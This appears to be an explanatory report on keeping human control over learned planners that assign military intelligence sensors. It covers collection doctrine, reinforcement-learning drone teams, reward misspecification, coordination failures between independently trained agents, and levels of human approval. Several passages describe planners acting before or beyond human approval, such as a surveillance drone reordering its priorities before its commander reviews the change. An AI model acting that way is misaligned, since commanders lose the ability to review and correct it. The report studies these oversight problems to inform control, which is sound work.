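# Human control of learned planners that task military intelligence collection

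## How intelligence collection is tasked and where an automated planner enters

Intelligence collection is the gathering of information about an adversary or area using satellites, aircraft, drones, ground sensors, radio intercept and human sources. Commanders ask for more of it than their sensors can supply, so someone has to decide which sensor to use where and when, a decision called collection tasking. In the US armed forces, a staff member called the collection manager does much of the daily work, turning a commander's information needs into ranked tasks for sensors.

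A planner is software that assigns collection tasks to sensors or to the aircraft, drones and satellites that carry them. A learned planner's choices come at least partly from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. Whether people keep control of such software depends on which decisions it takes over and from whom, so we start with how a staff plans collection without it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) divides the US intelligence process into six parts: planning and direction; collection; processing and exploitation, which turn raw data into a form analysts can use; analysis and production; dissemination and integration; and evaluation and feedback. All six run continuously during an operation. The definitive military text is Joint Publication 2-0, from May 2022. The step-by-step collection procedure is in a companion volume from July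 2017, which the Congressional Research Service still listed in January 2026. Both are doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Intelligence Series* describes as official advice, subject to the commander's judgment in all situations. A commander can therefore rearrange the default staff roles.

### One request, from question to delivery

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a commander who wants to know whether an adversary's air defences are working. A question this broad is called a "priority intelligence requirement". The staff can't observe the answer directly, so they narrow the question to one they can answer: where is the adversary's SA-20 battery, a long-range anti-aircraft missile unit, right now?

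*Joint and National Intelligence Support to Military Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) describes the rest of the procedure. Analysts break the narrowed question into specific requirements and observable signs, such as a type of launch vehicle or a radar emission, and group the signs by place. Each place is called a "named area of interest". The collection manager then validates the request by checking that no existing requirement covers it and that the answer is worth a sensor's time. Each validated request gets a rank, and the ranks for the whole theatre make up a single document, the joint integrated prioritized collection list.

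The staff next matches each requirement to a sensor. They compare the target's features and distance with what each sensor can detect, how far it reaches, how long it can stay and how soon it can return, then rule out any that weather, terrain or enemy defences would defeat. The most capable sensor is often the wrong choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a job that could go to an RC-135, a large signals intelligence aircraft, but that a smaller RC-12 or a drone could do well enough. Using one of those leaves the RC-135 free for work that only it can do.

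One test in this step is whether a sensor can deliver in time. The staff adds up the time needed to select the sensor, send the order, prepare the mission, fly and collect, process and analyse, and deliver. It rules out the sensor if the total runs past the time when the information stops being useful. As an invented example, suppose these steps take 20, 10, 60, 90, 45 and 15 minutes, or 240 in all, and the commander needs the answer within 180. Software that made selection and ordering instantaneous would cut the total to 210 minutes, which still misses the deadline. Using an aircraft already in the air would remove the preparation time and cut the total to 180, which just meets the deadline even with manual selection and ordering. Both savings together would cut it to 150. On numbers like these, most of the gain from a fast planner comes when it can redirect sensors that are already flying.

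The order then goes to a unit, the aircraft collects images or signals, analysts turn them into a finding, and the finding goes back to the commander who asked. If it shows an empty field, the location question is still open and the cycle starts again. Collection tasking includes instructions for the analysts as well as for the sensor, so changing the target mid-flight also changes the analysts' work. A planner that moved cameras without considering the analysts could produce a lot of imagery that nobody examines.

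### Who sets priorities, who approves and who may retask

In a joint headquarters, the J-2 is the intelligence directorate and the J-3 is the operations directorate. The J-2 develops and recommends the priorities, and the commander decides. At a regional command, the J-2's collection manager may submit the ranked list for the commander's approval through a collection management board. The J-2 chairs the board, and the J-3 and the subordinate commands should have seats on it. If a commander sets up such a board, it also validates requirements, allocates sensors and approves collection plans.

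A collection plan names the sensors the staff recommends for each requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the joint force commander to approve the plan before any order goes out. Joint Staff J7's *Intelligence Operations* (2019), a set of training observations that is not doctrine, has the J-2 rank the collection work, but the J-3, the operations directorate, must approve the allocation of sensors. It advises commanders not to leave collection to the J-2's collection manager.

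After the commander approves the requirements, they pass to whichever subordinate commander controls the aircraft, and a mission order goes to a unit. The unit makes the final choice of aircraft or team because it knows the maintenance schedule and how well trained its crews are. So even in the formal process, at least four parties shape a single assignment: the J-2, the J-3, the commander and the unit.

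Retasking, which means changing a sensor's assignment after a plan has begun, follows a shorter path. In the U.S. Air Force process, the joint force commander picks out urgent requirements in advance and validates them. The air component commander, who runs the joint force's air operations, can then consider them for retasking while missions are under way. The senior intelligence duty officer's team on the operations floor arranges the change with liaison officers for the aircraft and for the analysts.

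This arrangement matters for automated planners because it is the closest thing in current doctrine to authority limits, which are boundaries set in advance within which a planner may act without asking. The commander decides beforehand which needs may be moved ahead of others, but the duty team appears to decide which requirement loses its sensor. A planner that retasks a sensor decides both which need gets it and which requirement loses it.

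Tasking authority also varies by sensor. A regional command can usually task imaging sensors and shorter-range signals equipment. The National Security Agency controls signals systems with strategic reach unless it temporarily delegates that control. A planner that tasked a mix of these sensors would operate under more than one organization's authority, and someone would have to program the limits of each into it.

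Collection is less orderly in practice than the formal process implies. Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece (2014), in *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, interviewed 14 US soldiers who had worked with collection on deployment. The soldiers described unofficial requests for sensors outside the formal channel and the lack of a single system showing where all the air and ground sensors were. Some drones were loud enough to draw attention to nearby troops or, at times, usefully warn people off. The sample is small, and some of the equipment has surely changed since. But the findings suggest a weakness that better mathematics will not fix, because a planner that receives only the ranked list lacks information about informal requests, sensors on other networks and the effects of noise that an experienced collection manager may have.

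### The kinds of planner

Software has long been part of this work. The 2017 doctrine lists a Collection Management Tool, a suite of automated aids that regional commands use to plan and manage collection. The doctrine's description does not suggest that the suite learns from data. Planners that choose the assignments raise harder questions of control, and they differ in how they choose.

The oldest approach is an optimiser that works from written rules. Newman and DeSena (2013), in *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management*, described one from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. At the time, they wrote, staffs planned collection on a 24-hour cycle and improvised when something unexpected happened, which required constant input from experienced operators. The prototype combined incoming sensor data into an estimate of where the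 targets were, predicted how each possible sensor movement would improve that estimate, sent the commands, and repeated the process with the new data.

The paper calls this estimate an information state, meaning the system's current knowledge of things it cannot observe directly, such as a vehicle's position or type. Information theory provides a way to measure how much an observation would add to that knowledge and how much is lost as time passes without one. The planner weights the gains by mission priority and looks for the set of actions with the highest total. For example, suppose area A has priority 3 and a drone's visit would probably remove 0.2 units of uncertainty there, giving a score of 0.6. Area B has priority 1 and a visit would remove 0.5 units, giving a score of 0.5. The planner sends the drone to A. If a commander dislikes the result, an engineer can trace it to a weight or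 a prediction and change that.

Rules that people can read may still be poor rules. Newman and DeSena named translating a commander's needs into numbers as one of the key problems, and their own measure of value covered the quality of the battlefield picture but not whether a better picture helped the mission. The prototype was also not proven in the field. An early version, from 2003–2006, relied on a fixed prediction of how the data would combine. Only its successor, from 2006–2009, ran the full loop in real time, for modest numbers of sensors and targets, and the laboratory demonstrated it in a simulation of Baghdad.

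A trained policy replaces all or part of the search with a learned function that takes in what a drone or satellite observes and outputs an action. During training, software adjusts the function's internal numbers over many simulated missions until its actions earn high scores. Engineers still write the scoring rule, but the code contains no explicit reason for sending the drone to area A, and an unwanted choice is much harder to trace to its cause. In December 2020, the US Air Force put a trained algorithm in charge of the radar on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, so the approach has been used outside simulation at least once.

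A language-model agent enters earlier in the cycle. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text, and an agent built on one can take a question in plain English, break it into steps and pass instructions to other programs. In collection tasking, it would turn a broad need into specific things to look for in specific places, as the analysts did with the air-defence question. Its characteristic error would be to misinterpret the question and produce flawless tasking for a different one. If asked how many ships are in a strait, for example, it has to decide whether fishing boats count, where the strait ends and how old an image may be.

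Real systems can mix these. A language model might write the requirements, an optimiser assign the sensors, and a trained function on board each drone steer the camera. That system would be a learned planner even though the optimiser at its centre follows written rules. A person who approved only the optimiser's output would not have approved the requirements or the camera steering, which also affect what is collected.

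### What is in use, what is on trial and what is an aim

The fullest public record of an American attempt to automate satellite tasking is a pair of partly redacted papers on a programme called Sentient. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites, released them in February 2019. In talking points from September 2016, the NRO called Sentient a research and development programme that would turn the existing sequence of tasking, collection, processing and delivery into a "learning and adaptive cycle". The software was to take in data, work out what it meant and what was missing, and arrange further collection to fill the gap. The NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) also describes cataloguing normal patterns, detecting departures from them and forecasting an adversary's possible next moves.

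Both papers describe an ambition. The white paper presents Sentient as an environment for demonstrating technology that the full vision would need, and lists "autonomous tasking" among the features of that vision. The NRO wrote that analysts would take part throughout the cycle while tasking ran at machine speed. Analysts could be said to take part throughout if they only set the problem and read the result, or if they approve every satellite movement, but only the first role is compatible with machine speed. The released text does not make clear which role the agency meant.

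The pressure to automate has grown since. Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* reported that Chris Scolese, then the agency's director, said in September 2025 that the agency had launched more than 200 satellites in 24 to 30 months. Operators used to command satellites one at a time. Scolese wanted a user to be able to ask how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and have the system work out which sensors to turn, and when. He did not say users could already do this, and he did not specify a language model, though a language-model agent would perform the task he described. He also mentioned satellites called Big Impact that were testing autonomous operations in orbit.

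By May 2026 he was firmer about the reason, telling a conference that the constellation would outgrow what human operators can effectively manage, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office*. That was a director's forecast, however plausible, and not a measurement. The agency was expanding its use of machine learning to simplify tasking and plan missions across the fleet, and he considered the results "relatively easy" to verify. Some of this is therefore already in operation, but how much of the tasking proceeds without a person's consent is not public.

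The Air Force's work is at an earlier stage. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that Lieutenant General Max Pearson, the service's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, described a series of experiments that included "predictive sensor tasking" from live data feeds. The term suggests pointing a sensor at where a target will probably be, before anyone has confirmed a sighting. The experiments aimed to speed up targeting for long-range strikes, so few steps separate a collection error from the use of force. ExecutiveGov gives no results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a related programme, Oversight, for tracking many targets from satellites.

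Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on September 30, 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Army issued guidance the next day. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) lists reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition among the autonomous systems that the Army wants to field faster, by fiscal year 2028. The summary does not cover what kind of planner would task these systems or who would approve its choices.

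An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 has since set deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating the command's leader and October 1, 2027 for initial operating capability, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent wrote that a new combatant command needs authorization in statute. According to the National Law Review's reading, however, the president can establish one under existing law, and only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation.

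### Four drones and twelve areas

In a hypothetical case, a land force uses four drones to search twelve named areas of interest for a missile battery. A learned planner assigns each drone to an area every five minutes, sometimes to the one it is already watching. Anyone who had to approve every assignment would review 48 an hour.

People can supervise those assignments in two ways. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person consents, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person watching it intervenes. The difference is clearest when the person is busy or the radio link fails. An in-the-loop system then holds the new assignment, which may leave a drone observing an empty field, whereas an on-the-loop system carries out the assignment even if it is a bad one.

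A person in the loop who handles 48 assignments an hour must make a decision every 75 seconds on average, or decide on a batch of four every five minutes. The same person on the loop may go an hour without intervening. How often the person acts doesn't show whether they understand what the drones are doing.

If the four drones could stay up around the clock, the planner would make 1,152 assignments in 24 hours, the period that one approved collection plan used to cover. Whether these count as retaskings depends on how the staff wrote the plan. If the commander approved "drone 2 watches area 7 until noon", leaving the area early changes an approved assignment and needs somebody with the authority to change it. If the commander approved "four drones cover these twelve areas, in this order of priority", the same movements look like the detailed choices that doctrine already leaves to the unit.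 The drones fly the same routes under either plan, but under the second the planner has taken over the unit's discretion without anyone having to decide that it should.

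## How a learned planner assigns sensors and why the team is hard to predict

A commander who approves "four drones cover these twelve areas" has still not decided which drone goes where. The usual way to write that decision down gives each area a value and each drone a probability of finding what is there, then looks for the assignment with the highest expected total:

V = Σⱼ vⱼ × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)]

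Here vⱼ is the value of area j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that drone i detects a target there. Since 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that drone i misses, the product Π over the drones assigned to that area is the chance that they all miss. The same formula appears in work on vehicles attacking targets, such as *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011), where p is the chance of destroying a target rather than detecting one.

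Suppose two drones each have a detection probability of 0.8, and two areas are worth 10 and 6. Sending both drones to the first area gives 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 9.6. Sending one to each gives 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.8 = 12.8. Once one drone covers the first area, a second adds only 1.6 there but would add 4.8 in the second area. The value of assigning drone 2 to area 1 therefore depends on where drone 1 is. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, analyse this pattern of diminishing returns for teams whose members choose their own assignments.

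The formula treats the drones' misses as independent, but two cameras above the same cloud will miss together. The second look then adds nothing, and the total is 8 rather than 9.6. The formula also needs a value for each area, whereas a collection manager's list only ranks them, so someone has to supply the relative values. With these drones, sending both to the first area is the better plan only if that area is worth more than five times the second, which a ranking can't show.

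Four drones and twelve areas allow 12⁴ = 20,736 joint assignments at each step, and a computer can check all of them almost instantly. Planning ahead is harder because each move affects which areas a drone can reach next and what the team will know by then. With a decision every five minutes, one hour allows 12⁴⁸ sequences of joint assignments, or about 6 × 10⁵¹.

### From a formula to a trained policy

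Reinforcement learning replaces that search with trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step, the software for a drone receives an observation, such as the drone's position and recent detections, and picks an action, such as the next area to visit. The simulator then moves the drones and targets and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many simulated missions, called episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely.

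The trained function, called the learned policy, works fast in the field because it doesn't compare 12.8 with 9.6 or search through future moves.

Researchers usually model a team of this kind as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information, and "partially observable" means that this information is incomplete. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken in it. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives a formal definition, which in slightly altered notation is the list ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. For the four drones, the symbols have these meanings:

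- I is the set of agents, here the drones, and S is the set of possible true situations, including where the missile battery is.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to drone i, here the twelve areas.
- T gives the probability of each next situation after the drones have all acted, and R gives the single reward that they share.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations drone i might receive, and O gives their probabilities.
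- H is the number of steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Each drone i has a history hᵢ of its own observations and actions, and its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action, πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ. Training searches for the set of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σₖ γᵏrₖ]. Drone 1's policy can use what drone 2 sees only if a message adds that information to drone 1's observations.

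This restriction makes the problem far harder than controlling all four drones from one fully informed computer. By Amato's rough count, a drone with two actions and two possible observations has 2⁸ = 256 possible policies over three steps, so a pair has 65,536. Over five steps, each drone has about 4.3 billion and the pair about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In practice, training therefore finds a policy that scores well but is not guaranteed to be the best, and another run may find a different one.

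### Two recent systems

In *VISTA*, Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026) trained a planner for sensors that track satellites and debris. The researchers work at Spanish universities and at Indra Sistemas, a Spanish company with a defence business. The system maintains a catalogue of orbiting objects whose estimated positions become less certain until a sensor observes them again. As in military collection, there are more targets than sensors.

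Every five simulated seconds, the software for each sensor rules out the objects it can't observe. It ranks the rest by uncertainty and time since the last observation, and keeps at most 60 in the larger tests. A neural network compares those candidates with one another, with the sensor's position and pointing direction, and with the other sensors on its team. The network combines the result with a memory of earlier steps and scores each candidate, along with the option of holding still. All the sensors use the same trained network but have separate memories.

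With 12 sensors and 2,000 objects, there are up to 2,001¹² (about 4 × 10³⁹) joint assignments at each step. VISTA doesn't have to list them because each sensor scores only its own candidates. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much any one update can change the policy. The researchers trained the 12-sensor version on 100 million simulated steps, then fixed the network and tested it.

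The researchers compared the learned planner with several simple rules, a short look-ahead search and an older kind of learned planner with fixed slots for its targets. The strongest simple rule was expected information gain, which picks the observation that should remove the most uncertainty right away.

| Simulated test | VISTA | Information-gain rule | Older learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
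| 1 sensor, 30 objects: time until average uncertainty fell to 1 km | 13,245 s | 18,745 s | 19,245 s |
| 12 sensors, 2,000 objects: average uncertainty after five hours | 0.085 km | 3.4 km | 12.6 km |
| 12 sensors, 5,000 objects, no retraining: average uncertainty after five hours | 0.82 km | 29.9 km | 27.7 km |

These are large gains, but the comparison leaves out stronger optimisers. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues cite earlier work that scheduled observations of about 20,000 objects with 24 sensors, but they did not compare that method with VISTA. They also deliberately simplified the look-ahead search. In the simulator, every sensor had the same up-to-date catalogue, no messages were delayed or lost, and objects never manoeuvred. I think the results are good evidence that a learned team can beat simple rules under those conditions, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a network under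 attack.

In another test, four sensors of two types shared 240 objects. Pairs of active sensors chose different objects 98.27% of the time, helped by a reward that penalised duplication. The researchers then swapped the labels that told the network which type each sensor was. Each sensor worked as before, but the team divided the work badly, and average uncertainty at the end rose by 75.9%.

*Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to the drone example, built at Carnegie Mellon University with support from the US Office of Naval Research. Each drone has a grid map of where targets may be and how uncertain each cell is. Looking at a cell lowers its uncertainty, which then rises again because targets move. At each step, the new uncertainty is α² times the old uncertainty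 plus (1 − α²) times the starting level, where a higher α means information lasts longer. If α is 0.9 and a look cuts a cell's uncertainty from its starting level of 1 to 0.2, the uncertainty rises to 0.35 after one step and 0.72 after five.

A learned policy uses the map to choose the next waypoint. The drones exchange compact summaries of their maps and combine them cautiously, since two maps may contain the same sighting and counting it twice would make their estimates overconfident. In simulation, the version with a central map ended with about 20% less uncertainty about the targets than the learned and conventional alternatives. Cao and colleagues attribute a large share of this gain to the map itself rather than to the learned choice of route. They also showed that the system could run outdoors by flying two drones over a field of more than 7,000 square metres.

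### Partners that change during training

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents train in a shared environment, and each one's best action depends on what the others currently do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this the moving target problem.

In the two-drone example, drone 1's best choice changes as drone 2 learns. Suppose drone 2 currently chooses the second area 20% of the time. Drone 1 should then choose the second area too, because the expected team score is 11.4 there and 10.2 if it goes to the first. If further training leads drone 2 to choose the second area 50% of the time, drone 1 should choose the first area, where the expected team score is 11.2 rather than 9.3. The better choice switches when drone 2 chooses the second area about 31% of the time. Drone 1's earlier training taught it to prefer the second area, which is now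 wrong even though the areas and detection probabilities haven't changed.

An agent's expected reward can thus change while its own policy and the environment stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that this removes the guarantee that standard single-agent learning algorithms will settle on an answer. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that past experience may stop representing future interactions. A person who overrides one drone during learning can have the same effect on its partners' experience.

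Freezing the policies stops them from changing, but the team keeps whatever habits it formed in training. Suppose an engineer trains the two drones twice. In run A, drone 1 learns to take the first area and drone 2 the second. In run B, they learn the reverse. Both teams score 12.8, so the reward doesn't favor either arrangement.

If the force combines drone 1 from run B with drone 2 from run A, both go to the second area and neither watches the more valuable one. The score is 6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 5.76, less than half of either original team's score. Each policy worked well with the partner it trained with, so testing the original pairs would not have revealed the problem. A mixed fleet could produce this pairing if two contractors trained their drones separately, or if an update reached only some of the aircraft.

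There is good evidence for this kind of failure in simpler settings. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from separate training runs would crash half the time because they may have learned opposite habits. "Zero-shot coordination" means working with a partner the agent did not train with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that ordinary joint training optimises the score with the partners present in training, so a new partner puts the agent in situations that training did not optimise for.

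Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a remedy that uses known symmetries in a task to discourage arbitrary habits. If left and right are interchangeable, for example, a policy should not depend on everyone having chosen left. Their agents scored higher with independently trained partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a test based on a cooperative cooking game, the method helped in most layouts, but scores with unfamiliar partners remained far below those with familiar ones. Some agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

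These games have no aircraft or radio links, so a military buyer can't use them to estimate how often a mixed drone team would fail, but they do suggest an inexpensive way to look for the fault. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared mixing agents trained by one program from different random starting points with mixing agents trained by separately written versions of that program, and found no meaningful difference in scores. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by mixing agents from its own repeated runs, though partners trained by a different method may still behave differently.

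Language-model agents can also develop incompatible conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 each adopted a way of assigning roles that did not work with the other's.

### Rewards that miss the information need

A planner can coordinate its sensors perfectly and still collect the wrong information, because it is trained to maximize a reward that only approximates what the commander needs to know. When the approximation is poor, researchers call the problem reward misspecification.

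In VISTA, Leiva-Vélez and colleagues first rewarded low average uncertainty across the catalogue. With small numbers of objects and fixed ground sensors, this produced policies that neglected the objects with the most uncertain positions. Suppose nine objects each have an uncertainty of 0.1 km and a tenth has 9.1 km, so the average is 1.0 km. If all ten had 1.1 km, the average would be 1.1 km. The reward favours the first result even though the planner has nearly lost one object, which may be the one the commander asked about.

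The researchers changed the reward to give extra weight to the worst-tracked objects. This dealt with the neglect they had noticed but did not account for military importance. Their method for shortlisting objects includes a term for mission priority, but they set its weight to zero in the reported experiments. A force using such a planner would have to put its priorities into both the shortlist and the reward, then check that the planner's behaviour followed them.

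*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cooperative Air–Ground–Human Crowdsensing in Emergency Rescue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained at China's National University of Defense Technology to assign sensing tasks to drones, ground vehicles and people. It completed 18.42% more tasks on average than the alternatives. Its reward is the number of tasks completed at each step, however important each one is, with a penalty of 10 if any participant tries to move beyond its range. If a drone had time for either three short tasks or one long one, it would earn three points for the short tasks and one for the long task, even if only the long task could locate survivors.

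Cao and colleagues simplified their map by having the drones track whether something is probably present in a cell, but not which target it is. That may be enough for a search, but a commander who wants to know where one SA-20 battery has gone needs the system to distinguish it from other vehicles. A lower uncertainty score would not show that the system had done so.

Information needs also change during a mission. *Learning What Matters Now* (2025) models a search-and-rescue agent that collects several types of information, such as victims' locations and hazards, and whose priorities among them can change as it works. A planner designed this way can respond to a new priority if someone enters it. A policy trained with fixed values that receives no information about priorities will continue to follow the old ones.

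The discount γ is also a choice about what matters. It affects whether the planner waits for a later reward, but commanders are unlikely to review it. VISTA uses 0.67 with five-second steps, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. This seems to suit a catalogue that needs constant attention. But with the same setting, a drone that should watch a quiet road for an hour, in case a launcher emerges, would learn almost nothing from the eventual sighting.

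### Conditions unlike the simulator

A policy can also fail because conditions differ from those in training. In their single-sensor test, Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained VISTA on objects in orbits inclined 35 to 85 degrees to the equator, then tested it without retraining on a band centred on 150 degrees, where objects orbit against the Earth's rotation. Average uncertainty ended 68.8% higher than under the information-gain rule and slightly higher than under the older learned planner.

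The same VISTA policy had performed well when the researchers increased the number of objects from 30 to 120, finishing with 89% less uncertainty than the simple rule. Good performance after one change is therefore weak evidence of good performance after another. This version had only one sensor, so teamwork did not cause the failure, and a team would be exposed to it too. Statistical testing can reveal such weaknesses before use, but only under conditions that someone thought to include.

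Outdoor trials can keep some of the simulator's simplifications. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a group of drones learned to surround a moving drone and then did so outdoors without further training. Whenever the target was observable, the pursuers took its relative position from a location system that the drones shared, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. The trial supports the claim that the learned movement works on real aircraft, but it didn't test whether the pursuers could pick out an uncooperative target with their own sensors.

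### Opponents who adapt

An opponent, unlike the weather, may respond to being watched. Suppose a missile battery can be in either of two areas, and a drone can watch only one area at a time. If the battery is in the area being watched, the drone has a 0.8 chance of detecting it. If the drone always watches the first area, an opponent who notices will put the battery in the second, and the chance of detection falls to zero. If the drone picks either area with equal probability each time, the chance is 0.4 wherever the battery is.

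A planner that varies its choices is harder for an enemy to exploit, but its supervisors also find it harder to tell an intended variation from a fault. A single odd choice proves little, but supervisors can approve the probability of each choice in advance and check over many assignments whether the planner keeps to it.

Developers can train a policy against opponents that also learn. *AgilePE* (2026) does this for drones that chase and evade one another, using a varied pool of earlier opponents. During training, the drones learned to dodge and to flank cooperatively, although nobody had programmed them to do either. These skills are useful if the drones are meant to outmanoeuvre someone, but the designers learned what their team could do by watching it. A real opponent may also try something that no opponent in the pool did.

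*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) argues that the lack of formal safety guarantees limits reinforcement learning in safety-critical surveillance. It proposes a method that instead plans for a range of possible conditions and narrows that range as evidence arrives. This gives a probabilistic lower limit on expected performance, which trained policies usually lack. The limit depends on the mathematical model, so it can fail if an opponent behaves in a way the model excludes.

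### What joint training and explicit coordination can fix

The most common training method for cooperative teams is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information that no drone will have in the field, such as the true situation and the other drones' policies. Afterwards, each drone acts on its own history of observations and actions. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the centralised training typically takes place in a simulator.

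This helps with the moving target problem, because the training algorithm can account for what the partners are doing, and it can produce a team with matching habits. Lu and colleagues use it for their rescue planner. The method can't supply experience with a partner from another training run, correct a poor reward or make the simulator more realistic. If every drone has the same policy and that policy always takes its highest-scoring option, two drones with identical observations and histories will choose the same area. Lu and colleagues include a unique identity in each participant's observation so the policy can treat them differently.

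The drones can also coordinate by telling one another what they intend to do. Suppose both start on the first area, and each scores a move by how much it would add to the team's total. Drone 1 adds 1.6 by staying and would add 4.8 by moving, so it moves. Drone 2 then scores higher by staying, and the pair reaches 12.8. Paccagnan and Marden show that taking turns in this way always ends, after a finite number of moves, in an assignment where no agent can raise its own score by changing only its own move, though another assignment may be better for the team. In problems where a sensor always detects what is in its area, the best-designed individual scores guarantee about 63% of the highest possible total.

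The guarantee depends on the drones taking turns and using current information. If both calculate at the same time, both leave for the second area and the score drops to 5.76. At the next step, each calculates that it should return, and both go back. Delayed messages could keep them moving back and forth, because each drone would be making a sensible calculation from the other's old position.

Explicit planning has other drawbacks. A single controller can avoid such clashes by choosing for every drone, but it needs reports from all of them, and the number of joint choices rises steeply as drones join. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) describes planning methods for satellite constellations with explicit constraints and objectives people can interpret. Designers often simplify the models to run within a satellite's limited computing resources.

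A fixed rule can be easier to predict than negotiation or learning. In Lu and colleagues' system, a ground vehicle that detects a drone without enough power to move must go and replace the drone's battery. A supervisor can know this in advance, but the vehicle must go even when its own sensing task matters more. For the two drones, a runtime check could similarly block any pair of assignments that would leave the first area empty, if it received both in time.

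Without such a check, a person may have trouble seeing the error. The orders "drone 1 to area 2" and "drone 2 to area 2" are each reasonable alone, so someone who approves them one at a time has no reason to reject either unless the display also shows that area 1 is empty.

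## Which decisions a person approves, and when

The control a person gains by approving a decision depends on what they see and when they see it. They can approve the priorities and their weights, the authority limits, the whole plan, or a single assignment.

### Priorities, limits, plans and assignments

An approver who sets priorities sees a list of information needs, each with a number for its relative value. The approval covers every trade-off that the planner later makes between those needs, but not which drone goes where. People can easily misjudge how a number will affect the plan. In the two-drone example, the areas were worth 10 and 6, and the best plan sent one drone to each. Suppose a commander raises the first area's value to 40 to mark it as urgent. Sending both drones there then scores 38.4 and splitting them scores 36.8, so the planner leaves the second area unwatched, which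 the commander may not have intended. With a learned planner, the commander also needs evidence that the policy responds to the new number at all.

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that software can collect data but that deciding what matters most is subjective and depends on politics, personalities and international relations. One of Visser's scenarios shows how hard it is to keep that decision with people. When hostile ships appear, a Triton surveillance drone reorders its sensor tasks. The mission commander evaluates the new priorities and keeps the authority to call for a strike, but nothing in the scenario makes the drone wait for that evaluation, so the software changes what the force looks at first before the commander reviews the change.

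Authority limits might specify which areas the drones may enter, which sensors they may switch on and how much fuel they must keep. A person who approves these limits approves any action within them, including actions nobody has thought of. Limits written separately for each drone can fail to account for what the drones do together. Suppose each of four drones may leave its area for up to ten minutes to check a new sighting. If all four leave at once, each is within its limit, but all four areas are unwatched. A rule that at least one drone must keep watching area 1 would protect that area, provided someone thought of the rule in advance and software could enforce it.

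Someone who approves a whole plan sees a map and a timetable, ideally with the uncovered areas marked. This is the best view for finding gaps and clashes. However, the approval doesn't cover changes made after the plan begins, and the approver may not see which alternatives the planner rejected. A learned policy that chooses one step at a time also has no complete plan to show. It picks each drone's next area based on what the drones have just seen, so nobody can know at 08:00 where it will send them at 11:00. The staff can run the policy in a simulator and show the commander the resulting routes, but these are a forecast, since a sighting at 08:20 could send the drones somewhere else.

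When approving a single assignment, a person sees one drone, one area and one time, perhaps with a reason. A collection manager can judge this closely and may know, for example, that the drone's noise would give away a nearby patrol. Unless the display includes them, the manager cannot see the effect on other drones or the intelligence need that loses its sensor. The software still makes smaller choices, such as where the camera points within the area.

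### Consent, veto and standing approval

The approver can be involved in a decision in three ways. Under consent (in the loop), the planner waits for the person to approve before it acts. Under a veto (on the loop), the person has a fixed time to object before the planner goes ahead. Under standing approval, the planner acts at once within the limits of its authority.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives a finer scale of authority, running from most delegation to least:

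- **Full:** the subordinate decides and acts without reporting.
- **Inform:** the subordinate decides and acts but must report what it did.
- **Override:** the subordinate reports and goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval:** the subordinate plans, but needs a yes before acting.
- **Recommend:** the subordinate proposes, and the supervisor chooses the course and who carries it out.
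- **Monitor:** the supervisor plans, and the subordinate only comments.
- **None:** the supervisor delegates nothing.

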